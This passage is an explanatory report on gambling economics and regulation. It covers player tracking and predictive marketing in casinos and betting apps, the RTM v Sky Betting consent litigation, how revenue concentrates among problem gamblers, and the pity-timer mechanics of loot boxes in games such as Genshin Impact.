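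In a 2011 experiment that Heck and colleagues discuss, people looked longest at cues that predicted a reward only some of the time, but reliable cues increased their effort the most. If this holds more generally, an unreliable cue may catch a gambler's attention without making the gambler work harder for the reward. However, Shen and her co-authors found that people work harder for an uncertain payment. According to Heck and colleagues, researchers have not yet shown that uncertainty has all the effects in people that it has in animals, such as more vigorous responses to cues, or directly tested whether dopamine causes its effect on attention.

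People may not even divide into sign-trackers and goal-trackers. Human versions of the lever experiment record whether people look at the cue or at the place where the reward will appear. In a 2026 study, researchers repeated one such test after four months and found that it identified sign-tracking reliably but goal-tracking poorly.

Like Ferster and Skinner's work with pigeons, the rat experiments leave out the financial cost of gambling. Zack and colleagues kept their rats at 90% of normal weight, and sugar water was always a gain. In the gambling task, the worst outcome was a delay. The experiments support the idea that unpredictable rewards and win-paired cues can strengthen the pursuit of rewards, but they can't show how much loss people would accept as a result.

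## Player tracking in casinos and betting apps

Casinos and betting companies can link most bets to the customer who made them. They use these records to estimate what each customer is worth, to decide who gets offers and, increasingly, to look for signs of harm. Some of the most detailed public evidence of how this works comes from English court cases, especially a former problem gambler's claim against Sky Betting and Gaming.

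### Loyalty cards and the value of a player

A slot machine on its own records bets but not who made them. Players insert a loyalty card to earn points, and the card identifies them, so the casino can combine the records from every machine they use. In Schüll's account, these records include the size of each bet, the wins and losses, how fast the player presses the buttons, when they take breaks, and what they eat and drink. A betting app does not need a card because customers have to log in.

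Casinos usually value players by their expected losses, because actual losses depend on luck. The player in the earlier example loses an average of 60 dollars an hour, and the casino values him or her at that rate even on a winning day. It may therefore offer a free room to someone who has just won money.

A customer's predicted lifetime value also depends on how long he or she keeps coming back. In the simplest model, where the monthly loss and the chance of returning stay constant:

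lifetime value = average monthly loss ÷ (1 − chance of returning next month)

A customer who loses £100 a month and has a 90% chance of returning each month is worth £1,000. If a monthly bonus that costs the operator £20 raises that chance to 95%, the customer is worth £1,600 after the cost of the bonuses. An operator can therefore gain a lot by keeping a customer, even if the customer never bets faster or for higher stakes.

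Harrah's, an American casino company, became known for this approach under Gary Loveman, a Harvard Business School professor who became its chief executive. According to Schüll, the company also estimated a player's "pain point", the loss at which that person tended to leave. When a player neared that point, the casino could send an employee with a small gift, such as a meal voucher or credit. Credit prolongs play, but a meal interrupts it and may reduce that evening's losses. The casino still benefits if the player goes home less unhappy and comes back.

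Loveman also had his staff test offers by comparing customers who received them with similar customers who did not. This is a sound way to learn whether an offer changes behaviour, but a company that measures only spending will not learn whether its customers are glad they came back.

### Predicting who will leave and who will respond

Machine learning automates much of this work. To predict which customers will leave, an operator can take old accounts, mark those that went unused for, say, a month, and train a model to recognise the activity that came before. The model then estimates how likely each current customer is to leave.

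Bonuses are best aimed at the customers whose betting they increase most, who are not necessarily those most likely to leave. For example, one customer might have an 80% chance of betting next week without a bonus and 82% with one, while another has a 30% chance without it and 45% with it. The bonus adds 2 percentage points for the first customer and 15 for the second, so the second is the better target. An operator can estimate these differences by giving bonuses to a random sample of customers and training a model on the results.

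A model of this kind identifies the people whose gambling is easiest to increase. Some may simply like a bargain, while others may be struggling to stop. If the model learns only from later bets, it isn't trained to treat the two groups differently, so it could direct offers to vulnerable people without anyone intending it.

Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* describes several predictive models at Sky Betting and Gaming, a large operator. Some predicted how receptive a customer would be to encouragement, and another estimated how likely a bingo customer was to play side games. Others flagged "abnormally high activity customers" for better offers, although unusually heavy play can also be a warning sign.

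### VIP schemes and personalised bonuses

A VIP scheme can give an operator's most valuable customers bonuses, tickets to sporting events and an account manager who calls or messages them. For a wealthy customer who can afford to lose, this may be no different from an airline's frequent-flyer lounge. But operators choose members largely by how much they bet, so they risk selecting compulsive gamblers, who also bet a lot.

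Customers must often bet a personalised bonus several times before they can withdraw it. A £100 bonus that must be bet ten times requires £1,000 of bets. At a 4% house edge, those bets lose £40 on average, so the bonus is worth about £60 to the customer. A bonus also gives someone who has stopped gambling a reason to start again.

Britain's Gambling Commission tightened its rules on VIP schemes in 2020. An operator must check that a customer can afford the spending and look for signs of harm before making them a VIP, and a senior executive must oversee the scheme. That year the Commission penalised the bookmaker Betway for inadequate checks on several VIP customers. In 2022 it fined Sky Betting and Gaming for sending a free-spins promotion to people who had excluded themselves from gambling, even though the company's own records identified them.

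### Sky Betting and Gaming's profile of one customer

The claimant in the Sky Betting case is known as RTM because the court protected his identity. His lawyer, quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), said he had lost more than £45,000 with the company over almost ten years. The case concerned about two years of that period, from 2017 to early 2019, when he had overcome his gambling problem.

RTM asked the company for the data it held on him and obtained more through the court case. According to evidence Computer Weekly reported in *High Court*, the company kept about 500 behavioural data points on each customer and updated them continuously. Its marketing team used them to predict how customers would respond to its campaigns, then adjusted the campaigns based on the actual responses. RTM said he was astounded by the scale of this, and the judge believed him.

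One customer received no direct marketing between opening his account in April 2017 and late July. After that, according to Decision Marketing, he got many emails offering bonuses and new products or reminding him how much he could have won. The company labelled him a "high-value" customer and, The Guardian reported, was keen to win him back when he stopped playing.

The company also had a system for cutting off marketing to people at risk, but the system never cut off marketing to RTM. The judge found that the system's financial triggers were too high for a man of his income to reach, even when he was betting all the money he could get. Some of the company's witnesses accepted that its most attractive customers might also be the ones most at risk.

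RTM's heavy gambling led to more marketing, so the two would have risen together whether or not the marketing made him gamble more. His profile therefore does not prove that the emails increased his gambling. He claims that the marketing increased his losses, but no court has yet decided how much it did, because the judge postponed the question of compensation.

The judge called the profiling "parasitic on" the collection of data and the sending of marketing, meaning that it had no separate purpose and so no separate legal justification. Several news reports said she had called the profiling "parasitic", as if she were accusing the company of feeding on its customers.

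### The ruling on consent and the appeal

Under data protection law, the company needed RTM's consent for its cookies (small files that track browsing) and its marketing emails. Its records appeared to show that he had consented. In April 2017 he clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner. The company recorded a change in his marketing preferences on 26 July, and the emails began two days later. In April 2018, shortly before stricter European rules took effect, he ticked boxes to confirm he had read and accepted new terms and a new privacy notice, and he kept his existing marketing preferences. He said he hadn't read the notice and remembered almost none of this.

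On 23 January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in his favour in the High Court. She accepted that he wanted the marketing, and perhaps even craved it, but held that he had not freely consented because his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose. Her reasoning is close to the distinction between wanting something and endorsing it on reflection. In her view, his clicks showed that he wanted to get on with gambling, which fell short of the consent the law required.

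The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed her decision on 21 April 2026. In *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd*, Lord Justice Warby (2026) held that consent is an outward act. A company has to show that the customer did something to signal agreement, and that this signal was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Judges should assess these qualities from the dealings between the two sides, including the information the company provided and whether it offered a real choice, rather than from what was in the customer's mind.

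He relied on the wording of the legislation, which defines consent as an indication of a person's wishes, and on earlier European rulings. He also reasoned that however well a company designs its forms, some customers will have an addiction it cannot detect, so under the High Court's test it could never be sure of obeying the law. The same would be true of a shop selling alcohol, or of any business whose customer had secretly been threatened into agreeing. He also found the High Court's standard unclear, since the court treated consent as a matter of degree without saying how much was enough.

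Collins Rice had anticipated the practical objection. She accepted that no system could remove the risk, but held that the company should bear it, because it did not need to send marketing to let people gamble and sent it for its own commercial reasons. This is a good argument for making operators bear the risk of marketing to people who cannot resist it, but a weaker one for changing the meaning of consent, which has to be the same for every business that handles personal data. Warby thought it was for Parliament to fill such gaps in the protection of gamblers.

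The appeal judges also found that the company had not had a fair chance to answer the High Court's reasoning, because RTM had never argued that his addiction invalidated his consent. They corrected a factual point too, finding that the company built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions and that there was no evidence it used cookies to personalise the emails RTM complained about. Better cookie banners would therefore have done little to prevent this kind of targeting.

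The company conceded that its early method of getting cookie consent was inadequate, and the High Court still has to decide whether the company used RTM's data unfairly. Warby suggested that using a customer's data might be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that something had compromised the customer's ability to choose. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, took a similar position when it revised its guidance on 4 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *UK Data Protection Consent*, a vulnerable person's consent can be valid under the guidance, but relying on it may still be unfair.

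RTM has asked the UK Supreme Court to decide, among other questions, whether consent is purely objective. The court gave him permission to appeal in part on 28 September 2026 (*Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)*, 2026).

### Detecting harm with the same data

Operators argue that they can protect customers only if they track them. Someone who feeds cash into a machine anonymously can lose a month's wages without anyone noticing, whereas an account shows rising deposits, late-night sessions, cancelled withdrawals and attempts to win back losses. Operators can also use loyalty cards to enforce spending limits. After the 2025 ruling, Sky Betting and Gaming said it had made significant changes to its controls over the previous six years.

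Research supports the idea that account data can reveal gambling harm. In *Using machine learning to retrospectively predict self-reported gambling problems in Quebec*, Murch, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) compared the betting records of an online operator's customers with their answers to a problem gambling questionnaire. Their models distinguished customers with gambling problems from those without much better than chance. A questionnaire is a better measure of gambling problems than self-exclusion, which other models try to predict, because many people with problems never exclude themselves and some people without serious problems do.

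Even a fairly accurate model produces many false alarms when few customers have a problem. Suppose 300 of an operator's 10,000 customers are problem gamblers, and the model flags 80% of them and 20% of everyone else. It will flag 240 problem gamblers and 1,940 other people, so only about one flag in nine is correct. That would be a poor basis for closing accounts but a much better one for stopping bonus emails, since a customer wrongly flagged loses only some advertising. The operator loses more, because it gives up the extra income the emails would have brought in from all 2,180 customers.

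The size of a customer's losses is not a reliable sign either, because betting records alone do not show what the customer can afford. RTM's losses were small enough to stay below Sky Betting's triggers, although they took all his money. Lee Gibson, a property owner with substantial rental income, lost nearly £1.5 million in more than 30,000 bets with Betfair between 2009 and 2019. He sued, and in December 2025 the Court of Appeal upheld a finding that Betfair "neither knew nor ought to have known" he was a problem gambler (ReadWrite, *Court rejects punter's Betfair gambling losses appeal*, 2025).

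An operator that has identified people at risk can tell them what it knows about their gambling. Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Reaching out to big losers*, a randomised trial among the heaviest-spending customers of Norway's state gambling company. Some customers received a phone call about their losses, some received a letter, and the rest were not contacted. Both contacted groups cut their gambling more than the group that was not contacted, and those who received a call cut it most. The trial measured gambling only with that company, so it could have missed betting that people moved elsewhere. Still, it is evidence that a company can use its records to reduce gambling as well as to increase it.

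### The conflict of interest

Critics doubt that private operators will use the data this way when it costs them money. A company that phones its biggest losers and persuades them to cut back loses revenue from some of its most valuable customers. Norway's state company has a public duty to limit harm, so its willingness to make the calls is weak evidence of what a commercial bookmaker would do voluntarily. At Sky Betting, the marketing models singled RTM out while the safety system missed him. This would be expected if the company put more effort into finding valuable customers than vulnerable ones, though it could also have set its safety triggers badly by mistake.

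English negligence law does little to correct this. Clifford Chance's *UK Court of Appeal confirms no change to duties owed* (2025) says the Gibson ruling confirmed that operators owe gamblers no general duty of care. In November 2026 the High Court also dismissed a claim against Betfair's operator by the family of Luke Ashton, who had taken his own life. Tupikova's *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair* (2026) reports that the court refused to turn the Gambling Commission's code into a duty of care. A lawyer quoted in Evans's *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (2026) said the decision narrowed the circumstances in which a court will hold that an operator knew of a customer's disorder.

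If liability depends on what an operator knows, the operator may be safer not looking closely at its customer data. Basing liability on what it ought to have known reduces this incentive, but only if judges expect it to search its data for signs of harm as carefully as it searches for sales opportunities. The Gambling Commission's rules address the problem more directly by requiring online operators to monitor customers for harm and stop marketing to those who show strong signs of it, whether or not a customer could win in court.

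## How much revenue comes from the heaviest users

The larger the share of a gambling company's revenue that comes from vulnerable customers, the more it would lose by protecting them. Account records show the share that comes from the biggest spenders, and surveys can estimate the share from people with gambling problems. These shares are easily confused but can differ, because a wealthy person can lose a lot without having a problem, and a poor person can have a serious problem while losing much less.

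### Measuring concentration

Suppose ten customers lose £2, £3, £5, £10, £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £600 in a year, or £1,000 in total. The top 10% of customers, here one person, provides 60% of the revenue, and the top 20% provides 80%. A Lorenz curve shows the whole distribution by plotting the cumulative share of spending against the cumulative share of customers, ranked from the smallest spender to the largest. In this example, the bottom half of customers provides 3% of revenue, the bottom 80% provides 20% and the bottom 90% provides 40%. If everyone spent the same, the curve would be a straight diagonal line. The further it falls below that line, the more concentrated the spending.

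If the customers who lost £200 and £50 have gambling problems, then problem gamblers provide 25% of the revenue. Nobody could work out that figure from the spending records alone.

The share of revenue that comes from the heaviest users depends on who counts as a customer. If a company has ten customers and the top two provide 60% and 20% of its revenue, the top 10% is one person with a 60% share. If the company also counts ten people who opened accounts but never bet, the top 10% becomes two people with an 80% share. Ranking people by how much they lost also gives the top group a higher share than ranking them by how much they staked, partly because the biggest losers include people who were just unlucky.

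### British online accounts

Some of the most detailed records come from *Patterns of Play* (2022), a study of online gambling in Great Britain by NatCen, a social research organisation, and two University of Liverpool professors. Seven operators supplied records for 139,152 accounts from July 2018 to June 2019. The researchers sampled frequent gamblers more heavily, then weighted the results to represent all 10.23 million accounts at these companies.

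| Product | Customers, ranked by amount staked | Share of operators' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Betting | Top 1% | 36.4% |
| Betting | Top 10% | 79.1% |
| Slots | Top 1% | Just over 40% |
| Bingo | Top 0.5% | 26.5% |
| All gambling | Top 10% | 79.0% |

The top 1% of slots players lost an average of £10,491 each over the year. If they provided just over 40% of the revenue, the other 99% lost less than £160 each on average. An operator would then need more than 65 average players from the 99% to replace the revenue from one player in the top 1%.

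Ranking customers by losses gives similarly high figures. According to SBC News' *GambleAware study recognises deep contrasts of UK online gambling* (2021), the 5% of accounts with the highest losses provided at least 70% of revenue in each of betting, slots, virtual casinos and live casinos.

These figures describe accounts, and many people have several. In a later survey of some of the same customers, about 60% said they had also gambled online with at least one other company that year. An account with modest losses could therefore belong to someone losing heavily elsewhere. Researchers could use bank records to add up a person's payments to different companies and compare the total with their income. The NatCen data also predate Britain's ban on automatic play and very fast spins in online slots, so the shares may have changed.

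### Revenue from people with gambling problems

Researchers estimate how much revenue comes from problem gamblers by asking people what they spend and giving them a screening questionnaire. One such questionnaire, the Problem Gambling Severity Index, has nine questions, such as whether people have bet more than they could afford or felt guilty about gambling. Each answer scores from 0 to 3. A total of 8 or more indicates problem gambling, and 3 to 7 indicates moderate risk.

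The best-known estimate is in the Australian Productivity Commission's *Gambling* (2010). The commission, an independent body that advises the government, analysed seven surveys from five states and estimated that, on average, 41% of spending on gaming machines came from problem gamblers, who made up about 0.7% of adults. Another 19% came from moderate-risk gamblers. Problem gamblers lost around A$21,000 a year on average. In its 1999 inquiry, the commission had put their average loss at about A$12,000, compared with just under A$650 for other gamblers.

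The 41% figure is uncertain because the individual estimates ranged from 22% to 60%, depending on the survey and the method. Clubs Australia, which represents venues that get most of their revenue from the machines, argued that problem and moderate-risk gamblers together provided at most 23%. The researchers Livingstone and Woolley used the same data and got about 44%. The commission thought the data suited neither calculation well but found the researchers' assumptions more realistic. Its own lowest estimate for the combined group was 42%.

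A more recent study covers Connecticut, where Volberg (2024), in *2023 CT Problem Gambling Prevalence Survey*, estimated that 1.8% of adults were problem gamblers.

| Product in Connecticut | Share of revenue from problem gamblers |
|---|---|
| Betting on sports | 51.0% |
| Casinos, in person | 36.6% |
| Casinos, online | 21.4% |
| Lotteries | 12.4% |
| All legal gambling | 21.5% |

The sports betting figure needs particular caution because it may depend on what a few dozen people remembered spending. The population survey reached 5,239 adults, with a response rate of 12%. About 94 people make up 1.8% of that sample, and only some of them would have bet on sports.

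CT Mirror reports from the same research that problem and at-risk gamblers combined, who made up less than 7% of residents, produced nearly 71% of the state's legal gambling revenue. Subtracting the problem gamblers' 21.5% leaves roughly 49% from people who were only at risk. Critics and defenders of the industry can therefore cite very different shares, depending mostly on how severe someone's symptoms must be to count.

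### From heavy spending to compulsion

Gambling suppliers told the Productivity Commission that the "80-20 rule", under which 20% of customers provide 80% of income, applies to them as it does to other industries. At one large club, fewer than 1% of loyalty card holders accounted for about half of the gambling recorded on the cards. Some heavy spenders are rich and enjoy gambling, and the commission agreed that concentration like this is not, by itself, a sign of problem gambling.

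The commission objected that the risk of problems rises with spending, so a group of heavy gamblers will probably include many problem gamblers even if a particular member is fine. Testing this requires data that link each person's spending to their harm, income or regret. Estimates based on the severity index already include some of this information, since its questionnaire covers guilt and financial trouble.

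The technical report for NatCen's *Patterns of Play* (2023) makes the connection more directly, using a survey of customers whose accounts NatCen had already studied. Two of the seven operators emailed invitations to 16,935 account holders in September 2021. The researchers analysed 1,806 responses, comparing people's answers with their losses in 2018–19.

| Answer in 2021 | Lost 1p to £100 in 2018–19 | Lost more than £700 |
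|---|---|---|
| Reported at least one of ten gambling harms in the past year | 16% | 39% |
| Had regrets about their gambling | 5% | 21% |
| Had less spending money because of gambling | 7% | 25% |
| Had tried to stop or cut down | 16% | 36% |
| Thought they had ever had a gambling problem | 3% | 24% |

Heavier spending clearly predicted more harm and regret two years later. But 61% of the people in the highest group reported none of the ten harms, and about three quarters had never thought they had a problem. £700 a year is less than £2 a day, so the highest group was not made up of extreme gamblers, and the survey cannot show how common harm was among people losing £10,000. It also left out closed and blocked accounts, so it probably missed some people who had stopped because gambling had harmed them.

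Regret is an imperfect sign of compulsion, since a person can regret losing money without having had trouble stopping. The survey also asked people who had reduced their online gambling how hard it had been. Among those who had lost more than £700, 19% said it was difficult or very difficult, compared with 2% of those who had made a profit, though 68% of the group with the larger losses found it easy. These figures probably understate the difficulty of cutting down, because they leave out people who tried and failed.

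Income is a better test of whether the biggest spenders are mostly rich people who are happy with what they spend. Of the respondents who had struggled financially in 2018–19, 25% had lost more than £700, compared with 12% of those living comfortably. In the full account data, 30.4% of the people who lost more than £2,000 on slots, casino games, bingo and similar products lived in the most deprived fifth of areas. For betting, the figure was 21.9%, close to the 20% expected from an even spread across areas. NatCen points out that some of these people may have been better off than their neighbours, but the figures don't suggest that heavy losses fall mainly on the wealthy.

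Clark, in an article from the University of California San Diego, describes a study of the effects of legalising online gambling in US states. The researchers found that legalisation increased irresponsible gambling spending more among people with lower incomes than among those with higher incomes.

Among NatCen's respondents who still gambled, 21% of those who had used their accounts only for games such as slots and bingo scored as problem gamblers, compared with 6% of those who had only bet on events such as football. Slots and casino games may cause more harm, or they may attract people who are already struggling, but either way the same annual loss is more worrying in those games than in event betting.

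### Spending in mobile games

Many mobile games are free to start and earn money from in-game purchases. *The Many Faces of Monetisation* (2023), by Zendle, Flick and colleagues, analyses $4.7 billion of this spending by more than 69 million players. It found that games differ greatly in how much they depend on their biggest spenders. Games Globally's *Mobile Game Monetization* summarises the results using names based on the Pareto principle, or 80-20 rule.

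| Type of game | Average spending by the top 1% of players |
|---|---|
| Uniform (players spend similar amounts) | $19 |
| Sub-Pareto | $138 |
| Quasi-Pareto | $660 |
| Hyper-Pareto | $1,700 |

In hyper-Pareto games, about 1% of players provide about 40% of the revenue, much the same share as in British online slots. But those players spent an average of $1,700 over their whole time in the game, while the top slots players lost more than £10,000 in one year, so similar concentration can mean very different costs to the heaviest spenders. Uniform games also show that a company can sell in-game items without depending on a few big spenders. Zendle and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to the whole mobile games market.

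Transaction records like these do not show whether players could afford their purchases or regretted them. The concern is greater for loot boxes, randomised items that players can buy, because surveys have repeatedly found that people who spend more on them tend to score higher on measures of problem gambling. This link makes it harder to assume that big spenders are just keen players with money, but it doesn't show that loot boxes caused their gambling problems.

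### Why a heavy scroller is worth less

An app funded by advertising can earn only a limited amount from each user, because there are only so many hours in which to show them adverts. Suppose it shows a user 100 adverts an hour and advertisers pay £5 per thousand views. The app then earns 50 pence an hour, or £1,460 a year from someone who scrolls for eight hours every day. Even a user who scrolled 24 hours a day would bring in only £4,380 a year.

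Gambling can cost far more per hour. NatCen found that online slots players lost an average of 31.8 pence a minute, or about £19 an hour, and casino players lost £1.17 a minute, or about £70 an hour. Only 1.2% of accounts used for gaming (slots, casino games, bingo and poker) had the equivalent of eight full days of playing time over the year. That is about half an hour a day, which would be normal on a social media app and would earn the app in the example £96. Most of these heavy players mainly played slots, and they spent nearly £5,000 on average.

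Heavy users account for a larger share of revenue in slots than in advertising-funded apps because a gambler can lose more by playing longer, playing faster or betting more per spin, while a scroller can mainly scroll for longer. If the heaviest 1% of an app's users scroll for ten times as long as the average user and see adverts at the same rate, they provide 10% of its advertising revenue, far less than the 40% that comes from the top slots players. Advertisers may also pay less to show the same person an advert for the fiftieth time.

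An advertising-funded app would therefore lose less revenue by helping its heaviest users cut back. It has more reason to add a few minutes to everyone's day, which may do little harm to each person but affects many more people. Hours are also a weaker indicator of harm than gambling losses, because a long session might be work, company or something playing in the background. To identify compulsive use, a researcher would still have to ask whether people had tried to cut down and which activities the app had replaced.

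### What protection costs a firm

When problem gamblers spend less, the effect on revenue is:

share of revenue lost = problem gamblers' share of revenue × reduction in their spending

If a safeguard halved problem gamblers' spending, and they didn't spend the money on another product, Connecticut's lottery would lose about 6% of its revenue and its sports betting companies about 25%. Australian gaming machines would lose about 20%, based on the Productivity Commission's average estimate. A venue with a 20% profit margin would then make almost no profit if its costs stayed the same. The Commission accepted that effective protection "will inevitably reduce industry revenue", but expected the loss to be gradual and thought other growth might offset it.

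The commission argued that venue managers' ordinary ethical motives needed the support of regulation because they conflicted with the financial incentive. Governments have a similar conflict. Gambling taxes provided about 10% of the tax revenue that Australia's states and territories raised themselves, which gave them a reason to be cautious about reforms that might greatly reduce gambling. The commission also argued that society loses less than the industry does when revenue from problem gamblers falls. Recreational gamblers' spending is some evidence of how much they value gambling, but problem gamblers regret their spending and find it hard to control, so it is weaker evidence of value to them.

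A company can come to rely on harmed customers without intending to. Suppose it tests a new feature on slots players and will keep the feature if revenue rises. The top 1% of spenders, who provide 40% of revenue, lose 10% more with the feature, and everyone else loses 6% less, perhaps because they like the game less. The company gains 4% of its original revenue from the top 1% and loses 3.6% from the rest. Revenue rises by 0.4%, so the company keeps the feature, without having tried to find vulnerable players.

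Limiting a customer's losses can sometimes increase a company's revenue, because customers who run out of money leave. In a simple model of lifetime value, a customer who loses £500 a month and has a 20% chance of leaving each month is worth £2,500. If a limit halves the losses to £250 but also lowers the chance of leaving to 8%, the customer is worth £3,125. But halving the losses increases the customer's value only if the chance of leaving falls by more than half, and the company has to wait longer for the money. A customer who reaches a limit can also open an account with a competitor, so the first company loses the revenue and the customer may be no safer.

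In NatCen's study of British operators, only a little over a third of the accounts that lost more than £2,000 received any message or call about safer gambling that year, and 0.8% received a phone call. Operators were more likely to contact heavy spenders than other customers, so they were not ignoring the risk. Some of the customers they did not contact may have passed earlier checks. NatCen still found the low rate surprising and recommended internal procedures to guard against the suspicion that commercial considerations were limiting contact.

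## Loot boxes in video games

A loot box is a container in a video game with randomised contents. Players can buy loot boxes or earn them by playing, and may get a hat for a character, a decorative "skin" for a weapon or a new hero to play as. In mobile games, the same system is often called gacha. A loot box always contains something, but the item the player wants is usually rare, so getting it may take dozens or hundreds of boxes. Many games guarantee a rare item after a fixed number of failures, which makes their reward schedule different from a slot machine's.

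### Paying for a draw

The free game *Genshin Impact* is one of the best-documented examples because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took action against its maker, HoYoverse. In its complaint, the FTC (2025) said that players advance by assembling a team of heroes with different abilities. The most powerful are five-star heroes, and players can get nearly all of them only from loot boxes, which the game calls Wishes.

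A player in Genshin Impact pays for a draw by buying Genesis Crystals with real money, exchanging them one for one for Primogems, and exchanging 160 Primogems for a token that buys one draw. The crystals come in bundles that don't divide evenly into draws. The $4.99 bundle contains 300 crystals, enough for one draw with 140 left over. The $99.99 bundle contains 6,480, enough for 40 draws with 80 left over. A draw costs about $2.47 at the price of the largest bundle, but players have to work this out for themselves. The FTC argued that the layers of currency hide how much people are spending, much as Schüll argues that credits on a slot machine disguise the value of cash.

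The game then builds suspense with a shooting star whose colour shows how rare the prize is, with gold for five stars. A silhouette appears, followed by the prize itself, with a sound like clinking coins. Because players learn the rarity first, a gold star can still end in disappointment if the hero isn't the one they wanted. This resembles a near-miss, and the slot machine research suggests that it could strengthen the urge to draw again without necessarily making people play for longer.

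*Genshin Impact* advertises a particular five-star hero for about three weeks at a time, with a timer that counts down to the minute. Players who miss the hero may have to wait a year or more for another chance. A player who stops to think may therefore miss out, whereas a slot machine player can leave and find the same odds the next day.

Some games make players collect a whole set of random items before unlocking the main prize. *Playing to Pay* (2025), a study of Korean mobile games, calls this "complete gacha". Many Japanese companies have agreed to restrict it, but the study found a few examples in Korea. The cost of a set is easy to underestimate. If a set has ten equally likely items, the first draw always provides a new one, but the last missing item takes ten draws on average, and the whole set takes about 29. A player who has nine of the ten may feel almost finished even though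 about a third of the expected cost remains.

### Guarantees after a run of failures

Suppose an item has a 0.6% chance on every draw. The average wait is 1 ÷ 0.006, or about 167 draws, and some players wait much longer. About 5% need more than 500 draws, which would cost over $1,200 at $2.47 each. Now suppose the game guarantees the item on the 90th draw if the first 89 have failed. The average number of draws is then:

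(1 − 0.994^90) ÷ 0.006 ≈ 70

| | No guarantee | Guarantee at the 90th draw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of draws | 167 | 70 |
| Players whose first 89 draws all fail | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| Most draws anyone can need | No limit | 90 |
| Average further draws needed after 80 failures | 167 | 9.7 |

Most players therefore get the item through the guarantee rather than by luck. Without a guarantee, the draws follow a random-ratio schedule, and a player who has failed 80 times is no closer to winning than one who has just started. With the guarantee, each failure brings the prize nearer, as it did for Ferster and Skinner's pigeon, so a player who believes that a win is due is right.

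With the guarantee, a player who values a hero at $50 should not start drawing, because the average cost is about $172, but should continue after 80 failures, because the remaining cost then averages only $24. Free draws can also bring a player to this point if they count towards the guarantee. Persistence after many failures is therefore a poor sign of compulsion in these games, although the guarantee can also lead people to spend money they would not have agreed to spend at the start.

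*Genshin Impact* publishes a base chance of 0.6% for a five-star hero, a guarantee at 90 draws, and an overall rate of 1.6% including the guarantee, or one five-star hero every 62.5 draws on average. A flat 0.6% chance with the same guarantee would give an overall rate of only about 1.4%, so the chance must rise at some point before the 90th draw.

The guarantee is also only for a five-star hero, not necessarily the advertised one. Half the time the player gets a different one, and the next five-star hero is then certain to be the advertised one. A player therefore needs one and a half five-star heroes on average, or about 94 draws, which cost around $230 at the largest bundle's price. The unluckiest players need 180 draws, which the FTC said would cost $360 to $540.

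A guarantee gives players more for their money if the price of a draw stays the same, but it can still be profitable. *Gacha Game* (2022) models how companies should price random draws for customers who behave as prospect theory predicts, including by giving too much weight to small chances. In the model, adding a guarantee to a box with constant odds raises profit by 90% as much as the best possible pricing scheme would. The paper traces the practice to the game *Granblue Fantasy*, which introduced a guarantee after 300 draws in 2016, and suggests that players welcomed it because a free item looks generous. The model doesn't show how much any real game gained, but it suggests that a feature that limits players' worst losses can also increase the company's income.

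### Loot boxes and problem gambling

If loot boxes attract people the same way gambling does, people with gambling problems should spend more on them. Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 gamers and found this pattern. They measured its strength with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with differences in another. The η² between the severity of gambling problems and loot box spending was 0.054, roughly equivalent to a correlation of .23, but for spending on other in-game purchases it was only 0.004. This difference makes it less likely that problem gamblers simply spend more on everything in a game.

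Those gamers knew they were joining a study about loot boxes, and the topic might have attracted people with strong views or bad experiences. Zendle and Cairns therefore surveyed 1,172 gamers who did not know the study's purpose (*Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, 2019). The link was almost the same, at 0.051.

The link between loot box spending and problem gambling may be stronger in teenagers. Zendle, Meyer and Over (2019), in *Adolescents and loot boxes*, found an η² of 0.120 among 1,155 people aged 16 to 18, equivalent to a correlation of about .35. Some of the teenagers' reasons for buying loot boxes resembled common reasons for gambling.

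In *Loot Boxes, Gambling, and Problem Gambling Among Young People*, Wardle and Zendle (2021) analysed a survey of 3,549 people aged 16 to 24 in Britain. According to *Loot box engagement*, a review of 16 studies, 12.1% of those surveyed had bought loot boxes in the past year, and 16.9% of these buyers were problem gamblers. Since 3.7% of the whole sample were problem gamblers, the rate among people who had not bought loot boxes must have been about 2%. The link between buying loot boxes and problem gambling remained after Wardle and Zendle accounted for other differences, including impulsivity.

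*Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* gives three possible explanations for the link between loot boxes and problem gambling. Loot boxes might cause gambling problems, they might attract people who already have them, or problem gamblers might have trouble controlling any spending in games. The study tested the third explanation in *Heroes of the Storm*, after the game's developer removed loot boxes. If problem gamblers overspent on everything, they should have moved their money to other items. Instead, they spent significantly less in the game, and people with more severe problems cut their spending by a larger percentage.

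That result is less certain than it sounds. In one analysis, the drop among problem gamblers was no longer significant under a stricter threshold that accounted for the number of tests. A before-and-after study also cannot rule out other causes. For example, people who have recently spent an unusually large amount on a game often spend less later, whatever the developer does.

The surveys are even less able to separate the first two explanations, because people answered each one only once. A 20-year-old who gambles and buys loot boxes might have started with either. To find out whether loot boxes lead to gambling, researchers would have to follow young people who have never gambled and see whether those who buy loot boxes are more likely to start. Even then, the buyers might already have been more willing to take risks. Loot boxes could also do both, introducing some people to gambling and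 taking money from others who already have a gambling problem.

Protecting existing problem gamblers does not require an answer to this question. *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 1*, a preregistered survey of 1,495 people who bought loot boxes and 1,223 who bought only other game content, found more risky use of loot boxes among people with gambling problems, gaming problems or high impulsivity. Risky users also tended to have lower wellbeing and more distress, and to buy boxes for reasons the researchers labelled "distraction and compulsion". They reported more absorption in games, similar to the link between absorption and gambling problems among slot machine players in Ontario. Here again, a single survey cannot show whether distress or heavy use came first.

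Researchers have more difficulty showing that particular features of a loot box cause any of this. Karhulahti (2024), in *Vitality structures in ‘addictive’ game design*, points out that effects such as the near-miss are already hard to replicate in gambling games, and that popular video games are much more complex. A *Genshin Impact* player might pay for another draw because of the animation, the deadline, the guarantee or affection for a character, and the surveys cannot show how much each contributes.

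### The *Genshin Impact* settlement

In January 2025, HoYoverse agreed to pay $20 million to settle the FTC's case. The company said it believed many of the allegations were "inaccurate" (Android Authority, 2025), and no court tested them at trial.

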